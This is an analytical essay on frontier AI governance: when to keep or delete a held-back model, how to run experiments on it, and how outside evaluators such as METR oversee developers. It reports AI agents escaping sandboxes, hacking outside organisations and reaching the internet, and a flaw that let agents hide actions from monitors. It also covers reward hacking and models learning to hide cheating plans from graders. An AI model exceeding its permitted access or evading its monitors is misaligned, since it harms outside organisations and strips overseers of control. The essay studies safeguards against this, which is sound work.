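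A model that is good at attacking can also help defenders. Researchers could use it to find flaws in important software and get them fixed before criminals have a comparable tool. This argument for keeping the model is strongest for cyberattacks, because a software company can release a fix within days. It is weaker for biological weapons, because learning of a new pathogen doesn't give anyone a vaccine.

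Investigators may need the model after an accident, but they can learn a lot from records alone. KTVU's list includes Anthropic's discovery in July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Staff discovered this by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. That kind of review relies on saved logs, which a developer could keep after deleting the weights. Investigators would need the weights to repeat an incident under changed conditions, for example to test whether clearer instructions would have made the model stop.

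The developer may also hope to repair the model. Because training was expensive, that hope is a commercial reason to keep the weights, and it can be hard to separate from the scientific one.

### Reasons to delete it

A stored model can be stolen for as long as it exists, including after the researchers who wanted it have moved on to other work. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the developer might not find out about the theft, because copying leaves the original in place.

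A company may be tempted to use a model it considers too dangerous for customers, because the model may still program better than the company's employees and other models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a finding by METR, published in November 2026, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. A company that leaves its strongest model in storage might therefore fall behind a rival that uses a similar one. The pressure to use the model would grow as rivals caught up, and a company that kept it for safety research could gradually start using it for other work.

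Deletion makes that drift harder, but it might also make the original judgment less honest. If managers expected to lose an expensive model whenever testers found a severe risk, they would have another reason to hope the testers found nothing. A strict deletion rule could therefore lead to fewer models being classed as dangerous.

### An invented example

A calculation with invented figures shows how these reasons compare. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.5% chance that a model will escape or be stolen while the developer keeps it. Suppose also that either event would cause $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.005 × $100 billion, or $500 million, so keeping the model makes sense only if research on it is worth more than that.

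That is a lot for research, but it's possible. Research that cut the chance of a similar $100 billion disaster from other models by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion.

The calculation needs a correction, because deletion doesn't bring the risk to zero. Somebody may already have a copy, or may steal the code and retrain the model. If *p* is the chance of the harm when the developer keeps the model, *q* the chance when it deletes the model, *H* the harm and *V* the value of the research, the developer should keep the model only if

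*V* > (*p* − *q*) × *H*.

With *p* at 0.5% and *q* at 0.2%, the research has to be worth more than $300 million. The case for deleting the model is therefore weaker when deletion is done poorly.

The risk also accumulates the longer the model is kept. If it is 0.5% per year, the risk over five years is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%, and the expected harm is about $2.5 billion (leaving *q* aside). Most of the research value may come in the first year, when the model is new and nothing else behaves like it. In that case, the best choice might be to keep the model for a year and then delete it, an option that a developer would miss if it never set a review date.

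A stolen copy would do less additional harm if rivals were about to reach the same capability. Daily Sabah reports that Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the major Chinese developers. Suppose the $100 billion of harm would be spread evenly over five years if criminals had nothing comparable in that time. If a rival published the weights of an equally capable model after six months, the stolen copy would add only six months of harm, or $10 billion. The research would then have to be worth only $50 million.

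But the answer depends on what the rival does with its model. If the rival guards its weights just as closely, criminals gain nothing from its success, and the requirement remains $500 million. A developer that argues "others will have this soon anyway" needs to show that criminals will have it too. Without that check, companies could all use one another's progress to justify weak security.

Rivals also affect the value of the research. If criminals will have a similar tool in six months, using the held-back model to repair software could be very valuable, but most of that value would be lost if the repairs came after that. Close competition can therefore strengthen the case for keeping a model briefly, to give defenders a head start, but weaken the case for keeping it for years.

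The weak point of the calculation is the 0.5% estimate, because nobody can measure the chance that a state will steal a particular model. If the true figure were 5%, the research would have to be worth $5 billion. The developer also receives much of the benefit of the research, while most of the harm would fall on other people, so a company that counted only its own gains and losses would keep models that it ought to delete.

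### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will keep

OpenAI faced this choice after deciding in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for future GPT-6 models. A base model is normally the version before post-training. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language report based on *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that OpenAI plans more reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good results. OpenAI also intends to study the causes of the model's problems.

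Going back to the base model makes sense if the later training caused the misbehaviour, because OpenAI could then keep most of what it paid for and try different rewards. If the cause lies in the base model, the same problems may return, so OpenAI would ideally learn the cause before it trains any successors. Neither report mentions whether OpenAI plans to work in that order, or whether it is keeping the finished GPT-6.1 Astra as well, which the study of root causes would presumably require. OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

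This retraining would count as further experimentation under the broad reading of the 2023 proposal if the model posed a severe risk, but OpenAI has not said that it did. The reports describe keeping the base model as the natural thing to do, and don't say that OpenAI considered deleting it.

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, according to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Its reasons include the interests of users who value a particular model, research on older models, and the possible welfare of the models themselves. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update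 on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The promise also covers some unreleased models, because Anthropic included those "deployed for significant internal use". That would include a withheld model that Anthropic's engineers relied on, but probably not one that staff had only tested. It is unclear how much use counts as "significant", and this may already matter. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. If that deployment never happens, the promise may not require Anthropic to keep the weights.

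Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous after heavy internal use. The 2023 proposal would have Anthropic consider deleting such a model. Anthropic could keep its commitment by storing the weights offline, since it did not promise to keep running the model. But it would then have to protect the weights from theft for as long as the company exists.

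## Which experiments may continue, and under what conditions

To learn more from a held-back model stored offline, a developer has to load the weights and run it. Some experiments add little to the risk the developer already accepted by keeping the model, while others give the model tools, new skills or a part in building its successor. The 2023 proposal covers them all with the phrase "any further experimentation", so a developer that wants to follow it has to distinguish between them first.

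### Seven kinds of experiment

Researchers add the least danger when they study the model's internal workings without letting it act. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can give the model a fixed text, record the activations, and stop it before it writes anything. With many such recordings, they can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise the pattern that accompanies a lie, for example, and then check for it when the model reports on its own work. Somebody still has to decrypt and load the weights, which gives a thief a chance to steal them. Knowing which patterns accompany a refusal could also help somebody suppress refusals. And a model reading a short text may not show the patterns that appear ten hours into a difficult task, so researchers will eventually want recordings from a model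 that is acting. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Goodfire, one of four outside groups that OpenAI signed up in November 2026, will analyse model internals to monitor training runs.

A dangerous-capability evaluation has to let the model act, because it measures what the model manages to do. Developers use it to find out whether the feared ability is real and roughly how large it is. Testers usually want a helpful-only version of the model, since a refusal would hide the ability. They therefore instruct a model with its full skill and weakest restraints to attack something. A successful run may also leave working attack code or a laboratory protocol in the logs, which then need protection much as the weights do.

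Tests of safeguards vary more in their danger. A successful jailbreak of a chatbot leaves some harmful text in a file, while a successful attempt to break containment means that the model got out. In OpenAI's containment tests before it restarted training in October, agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The tests also helped people outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, and that updated versions have since been released.

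Developers can also train the model further to make it safer, for instance by rewarding honest reports of what it did. This shows whether the fault can be removed, and comparing the weights before and after may suggest where it came from. However, training could hide the fault instead. If the program that scores the model's work also reads its reasoning and punishes any plan to cheat, the model may learn not to write the plan down. OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training recommend that automated graders never see this reasoning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. Testers also have to repeat their earlier evaluations after the training, because the results apply to the old weights.

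Training for greater ability uses the same methods with different rewards. It can show how dangerous skills grow with more training, which would help developers predict what the next model will be able to do. But it also makes the model more capable than any version that testers have examined. Evaluations during training can limit this problem only if they are frequent enough that the model gains little ability between them.

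Employees use a model internally to get work done, such as writing code, and what they learn about the model is mostly a by-product. The logs are a record of how it behaves over long real tasks, which tests imitate poorly. The danger comes from the model's access to other systems. At OpenAI, employees can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language report by IT之家. Internal use also has no set end, whereas an evaluation finishes when the testers have their score.

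*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts applying a system to certain real-world tasks as deployment. Under that definition, the 2023 rule against deployment would also forbid internal use. By contrast, OpenAI's *frontier governance framework* (May 2026) applies its risk process to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

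The last kind of experiment uses the held-back model to build its successor. The model might write the training code, produce training data or grade the new model's answers. This shows managers how much AI speeds up AI research, but it can also pass on the old model's faults. If the old model gives high marks to answers that only look correct, the new one may learn to produce them, and deleting the old model won't undo that. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output in later work, so that they can remove its effects if necessary. Faster research also leaves people less time to study each model before the next one arrives.

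### Why "research" is too broad a label

A permit for "research" would cover both the safest and the most dangerous uses of the model. Recording its activations on a disconnected machine is research, and so is using it to write its successor's training code.

Dividing the work into safety research and capability research is of limited help, because some experiments are both. OpenAI's containment tests were safety work, but they depended on agents that are good at finding flaws, and an agent that gets better at this also becomes a better attacker. When testers invent a way to draw out a model's hidden abilities, it can also be used to get better performance from the model. OpenAI also plans to give the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra more reinforcement learning. If this succeeds, the resulting model will respect its users' limits more reliably and will also be a stronger product for OpenAI to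 sell, so nobody could divide the run's computing time between safety and capability.

There is still a case for treating work to repair a dangerous model differently from work to make it more profitable. Otherwise, both would wait in the same queue. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved its research to more secure systems in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Giving safety work priority seems sensible, but exempting it from the conditions altogether would be riskier, because every team would then have a reason to describe its project as safety work.

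A better guide may be what leaves the experiment. If the only product is a written finding about the model, the work adds relatively little to the developer's capabilities. If the product is new weights, training data or code for the next model, it may add a lot, whatever the team intended. Suppose a team wants a held-back model to write 50,000 programming tasks that offer a chance to cheat, so that the company can test future models for cheating. The company could also use those tasks to train its next model to program. It could prevent this by storing them where the training staff have no access, which would do more than the word "safety" on the application. (The rule isn't perfect, since a one-page finding about which rewards work best could be worth more than the tasks.)

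### Tests that did harm

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had interfered with real organisations' systems during tests or training. KTVU gives the dates and victims of most of these incidents.

| Developer | When | What the model reached | Circumstances or cause, as the developer stated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May; disclosed on 18 September | Three companies | A test of Gemini's cybersecurity capabilities |
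| OpenAI | July; announced on 21 July | Hugging Face | Models left a sandbox during internal testing |
| Anthropic | Disclosed on 30 July | Three organisations | Misconfigured evaluations |
| Meta | Reported on 5 August | One company | A misconfiguration during tests by Irregular gave Muse internet access |
| OpenAI | 20 September | An outside company's chatbot | A configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access |

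METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had intended them to stay inside the sandbox. Running models without safeguards is a reasonable way to measure their full ability, but here it left the sandbox as the main protection. When the sandbox failed, the models reached the open internet with fewer restraints than any version a customer would get.

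Developers were often slow to discover incidents, or at least to disclose them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced its part in it. Google disclosed its incidents about four months after they happened, following an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic found its own by reviewing old records. *The Straits Times* reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the table is probably far from complete. Outsiders can't always tell whose model was responsible. Transluce, an AI evaluator, found that attempts to hack a Canadian government website resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute them to the company.

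This risk grows with the number of tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 runs and found three affected organisations. Assuming one bad run per organisation, the rate is about one in 47,000, which means the chance of at least one bad run is about 2% in 1,000 runs and 88% in 100,000. The estimate is crude because many of those runs probably had no way to reach the internet, and one misconfiguration can spoil a whole batch. Still, a developer that tests on this scale should expect rare failures.

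People disagree about whether any such failures are acceptable. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Sean Heelan, a security researcher who accused OpenAI of assuming that its training must go ahead and then trying to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks training should happen only if the company can guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Thezvi would accept some interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the possible damage and did pay, but he thinks the case may be very different if the damage could be catastrophic. A model in the 2023 scheme's highest class could cause catastrophic damage almost by definition, so compensation would be a poor substitute for preventing the accident.

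### Conditions for starting and stopping

A developer can set conditions for each experiment in advance. The researcher should first write down the question, why studying a less dangerous model wouldn't answer it, and what result would finish the work. Without a defined finish, a two-week study can gradually become permanent use. A written purpose also lets a reviewer notice when a team has started doing something else.

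The model should get only the access that the experiment's purpose requires. Staff should also get only the access they need, and someone who grades the results rarely needs the weights. A developer could match access and stop rules to each kind of experiment roughly as follows.

| Experiment | Access the model needs | An event that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading its internal workings | Fixed texts, with no tools | Somebody moves the weights off the approved machines |
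| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Practice targets inside the sandbox | Any contact with a real outside system |
| Testing safeguards | The safeguard under test, with the others still on | A second safeguard fails as well |
| Training to make it safer | Simulated tasks | The model recognises tests more often, or its reasoning becomes harder to monitor |
| Training to make it more able | Simulated tasks | A skill grows beyond what the safeguards can handle |
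| Internal use | The files for one task | An action that the user did not authorise |
| Building its successor | Selected code and data, with no power to launch training runs | The successor shows a fault that staff can't explain |

Isolation should limit the damage if the model ignores its instructions. OpenAI now combines sandboxes with virtual machines (simulated computers that separate the model from the physical machine) and a barrier that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. For tasks that require web pages, a developer may provide stored copies. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends that tests also include attacks on the system storing these copies and on every other service the model could reach.

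Monitoring makes it harder to isolate a model, because logs have to be sent to another system. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced its research systems' connections to the internet but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication services. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's testing agents later found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. The developer therefore has to treat its safety systems as possible escape routes for the model.

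OpenAI's monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token it produces. Help Net Security says these pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The Indian Express reports that the company wants monitors with high recall, meaning they catch a large share of real misbehaviour. High recall usually brings false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms alongside the ten real ones. People couldn't investigate that many properly without automated help.

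Stop rules matter most when nobody is sure what an alert means. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely violation of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default is therefore to pause, but the agent could still run for an hour first, long enough for 360 actions if it acts every ten seconds. OpenAI has since built a central control called Control Room that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, IT之家 reports, so most of the remaining delay comes from noticing a problem and deciding to stop. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, which would shorten that delay.

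These times also depend on the monitor seeing what the agent does. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The developer should keep records that a model can't alter, so investigators can reconstruct what happened. OpenAI recommends storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones.

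A limit on the number of runs reduces the chance of a rare failure, and a time limit forces someone to decide whether the work is still worthwhile. OpenAI applied a version of the limit on runs in August, when it ran smaller training runs and evaluations before its largest planned run. Some faults may appear only in larger runs, so the developer has to increase the size in steps and check the model at each step.

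Someone also has to be named as responsible, or each team may assume that another is watching. IT之家 reports that OpenAI would hold the senior leaders of a training run accountable for its safety documents and for the response to incidents, including in their performance reviews. The documents' reviewers would include the head of the research team or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, and each reviewer could veto the run. The head of research presumably also wants the run to succeed, so the value of the veto depends on the other reviewers. Thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff so that the decision isn't left to one level of management.

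### A safety case for one experiment

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally amounting to safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it would be hard to make the arguments as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how a company runs its training, and incident investigation. They apply only to reinforcement learning, so a model could complete its training under a strict safety case and then be used by the company's engineers under different rules.

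*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case defends the use of a system only "in a given context". An experiment is therefore easier to defend than a release, because the developer chooses the tasks, the staff and the number of runs, most of which are up to customers after a release.

Suppose a developer wants to run a held-back model through 200 hacking exercises over five days. Its main claim might be that the model will not affect any computer outside the test cluster. The argument could then proceed in four steps:

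1. The model has no usable route out. As evidence, the developer reports that agents of similar skill tried to escape, that staff repaired every flaw they found, and that a second attempt failed.
2. If there is a route after all, the monitor will notice the model using it. Staff plant imitation escape attempts in the logs and count how many the monitor flags.
3. Someone, or an automatic control, will stop the model in time. The developer holds unannounced drills and records how long they take.
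4. If all of this fails, the harm will be limited. The test cluster holds no real passwords, no customer data and no copy of the weights that the model could read.

A reviewer can challenge each step separately, which is much harder to do with a general assurance that the company is being careful. The reviewer can also ask whether one fault would defeat several steps at once. For example, if the monitor runs on the same machines as the model, an agent that escapes may be able to switch the monitor off.

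The evidence for step 1 is hard to collect safely, because testing whether a strong model can break out of a sandbox is itself dangerous. OpenAI's guidelines recommend running the test on copies saved during training, after analyzing its safety. A cautious developer could begin with an early, weaker copy, fix any flaws the test reveals, and then test a later copy. But the weaker copy's failure to escape is only limited evidence that the stronger one would fail, so some uncertainty remains each time the developer moves to a stronger copy.

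Thezvi thought full use of these guidelines would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice, but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worries about what he calls the enumeration pattern, presumably because a developer can address every risk on its list and miss one that was left off. OpenAI partly addresses this with pre-mortems, in which staff imagine before the run that it has gone badly and write down why. Thezvi would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This seems right for a held-back model, because serious accidents should be rare and a developer that waits for one before revising its safety case will have little to learn from.

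### How OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show how hard it is to judge when a stopped experiment can resume. After the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored code execution in a more restricted form and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many workloads involving Astra were waiting for more secure systems. But by September, its most capable models were in training.

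OpenAI made these decisions itself, and the evidence in Help Net Security's report is the company's own description of its new controls. Assessing each workload separately was a good idea, because a blanket restart would have treated a harmless calculation like a hacking test. But the controls proved inadequate. On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI described them, a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access, and the model queried an outside chatbot.

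This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether. (GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release later that month, was a separate case.) Teams of agents then attacked the research systems, and staff repaired the flaws the agents found. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until it thinks its safeguards are adequate.

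OpenAI had better evidence to support the second restart than the first, because it had tested its defences against the kind of agent they had to contain and published some unflattering results. It reported finding no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out a harder route, or one that the monitors would have detected but not stopped in time. The Tribune quotes the company's view that the tests found weaknesses and gave evidence that existing protections worked.

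OpenAI published this account on 23 October, 22 days after the restart, so outsiders could not have used it to object beforehand. METR and Redwood had separately found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported on 22 October. In November OpenAI said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it is released to outside customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these decisions. A restart after an accident arguably deserves at least as much scrutiny as a move to the next stage, because the accident has shown that an earlier judgment was wrong.

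### Anthropic's fourteen-day wait

As a precaution, Anthropic will not use a model that "advances the frontier" for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models until 14 days after training it. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a stronger one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company regards the wait as experimental. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards the legislation he proposes, for which he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days.

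The restriction covers capability research, so safety researchers can start work on the model at once. They have two weeks to find a fault before the model begins to influence its successors. This is a good use of the distinction between safety and capability research, because a project mislabelled as safety work gains at most 14 days. However, Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work and which models advance the frontier. As reported, the two weeks start when training ends, so the restriction might not cover a copy that staff save and use partway through training.

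The effect of a 14-day wait depends on how often the company trains a new model. If it trains one every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research for about 16% of its time as the newest, and a 60-day wait for 67%. With a 90-day wait, the company could never use its newest model to build the next one, though it could still use the one before. If progress depended entirely on having the newest model, four 14-day waits a year would delay it by at most 56 days. The actual delay would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

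The wait ends on a fixed date, whatever the safety researchers have found by then. By contrast, Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the postponement of its next training run beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. A developer could combine the two rules by setting a minimum wait and extending it until it has a satisfactory safety case. For a held-back model, the safety case matters more than the minimum wait, because the developer has already concluded that it can't control the risk with enough confidence, and waiting two weeks doesn't change that.

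## Independent experts and how much say they have

Under the 2023 proposal, a developer would consult closely with independent safety experts while working on a model it had held back from deployment. But "closely" could mean anything from a token conversation to a veto, and an expert can be independent of a company in some ways but not others.

### From notice to veto

A developer can involve outside experts in at least five ways. The times below are rough estimates for an experiment that lasts about a week.

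| Form of consultation | What the experts need to see | Time they need | What they should be able to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer informs them afterwards | Results, complete logs, and a list of everything that went wrong | Days to weeks after the work | Their findings, since publicity is their only influence |
| The developer asks for comments | A summary of the plan and earlier test results | A few days | Their comments and the developer's reply |
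| They review the plan beforehand | The full plan and safety case, the design of the sandbox, and the staff who built it | Two to four weeks, including time to attack the sandbox | Their review, without details that would help an attacker |
| They are present during the work | Live logs and alerts, every version of the model in use, and staff who can talk freely | The whole experiment, plus preparation | What they saw, and what the developer kept from them |
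| They can stop the work | All of the above, with agreed grounds for stopping | The same, with somebody always on duty | Each decision to stop, and any attempt to overrule it |

In the earlier example of the 200 hacking exercises, suppose the monitor runs on the same machines as the model. Experts who see a two-page summary will probably not learn this. Experts who review the full plan can point out that an escaping model could switch the monitor off. Experts who are present during the test may notice that the monitor has stopped working and tell the staff, but the staff could still decide to finish the last 20 exercises unless the experts have the power to stop the test.

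The experts rarely need their own copy of the weights, which could be stolen, because they can work on the developer's machines. But they need more access than a customer gets. To measure the model's abilities they need a helpful-only version, and to investigate deception they need its written reasoning, its activations and copies saved during training. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in an accident, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

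"Close consultation" seems to require at least that experts review the plan beforehand, since experts who only comment on a summary are hardly being consulted closely. An expert whose consent the developer needs is more than a consultant. A developer could also choose something in between, such as letting the experts pause an experiment for three days while the company's board decides whether to continue. The board could still overrule them, but only after learning about the problem.

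### Tests of independence

An independent expert's income and standing should not depend on what the expert concludes. METR, which has done more of this work than any other outside group, is a good test case for this standard.

METR takes no payment for assessing companies' risks, according to its *Featured Research*. It relies on donations, and its *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that the donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and the UK's AI Security Institute. However, AI companies do give METR access to their models and free tokens, for which they normally charge customers. METR's staff don't profit from the tokens, but the organisation couldn't study the strongest models without them. Its investigation of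 the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense.

The developer also chooses its evaluators, which experts have criticised, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A company can influence a report without dictating its contents by picking the group with the most lenient reputation. It could avoid suspicion of doing so by letting a public body choose from a list of qualified groups.

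A company's power to dismiss its evaluators matters as much as its power to choose them. If it can dismiss them after a bad report, they have to consider whether they will lose access each time they criticise the company. A fixed term would help, provided the company couldn't withhold the information they need until the term ended.

NDTV cites an earlier Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

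Evaluators may also hope to work for the AI company later or sell their own company to it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its new outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to thezvi. Evaluators could promise not to take a job with the company or sell to it for a year or two after an assessment, but some of the few people with the right skills would then refuse to become evaluators.

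Anthropic has published four requirements of its own for evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists them as expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Independence means owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial condition, but it is harder to see how any evaluator could be operationally independent while the company controls their access. The requirements also don't specify who chooses or dismisses the evaluators.

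### What the 2023 authors and their colleagues wanted

In section 4.2 of their paper, Anderljung and colleagues justify their conditions on outside scrutiny before a release. Testers need experience because drawing out a new model's abilities is partly an art. They need the whole system, including the features customers would get, to test it under realistic conditions. Their time and resources should match the level of risk, since a shallow audit may give false assurance. Whoever publishes the results should take care with privacy, trade secrets and dangerous information.

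The last condition is that outsiders should be able to assess changes to a model quickly, before they take effect. This condition was meant for updates to released models, but it arguably matters more for a held-back model, which the developer may retrain every few days, so that an outside review of one version might not apply to the version in use later that week. None of the conditions gives outsiders the power to veto the developer's decisions.

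The paper cites a survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), to show that experts supported outside audits. The survey team, which included Anderljung, invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that the leading companies should commission third-party audits of their models before deployment, and 93% agreed that a company should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

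These figures are very high, but they come from a small, hand-picked group surveyed in 2023, before anyone had to apply such a rule to a valuable model. Respondents also didn't have to agree on what "sufficiently dangerous" meant or who would decide, so someone could support both statements and still want the company to make the final decision.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company have embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

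Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it aims to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. METR keeps the six apart from its other staff, so even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work.

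METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

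Under the reported terms, METR has a strong right to speak but no right to stop an experiment, delay a release or demand that Anthropic delete a model.

METR's 5 November report on Anthropic came from a project separate from the embedded arrangement and under different terms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began well before that arrangement, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the reason.

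The researchers used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's best score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but considered this share very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate also drew on surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

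METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published, partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider with access only to the public models would have underestimated the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

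The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which METR pointed out itself. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's researchers also disagreed about how to interpret some of the data.

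Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could disclose only that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did. McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but a company with something to hide could also use it. The embedded evaluators have better terms on this point.

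The report also mattered for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. METR had no power to declare the threshold crossed, and McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

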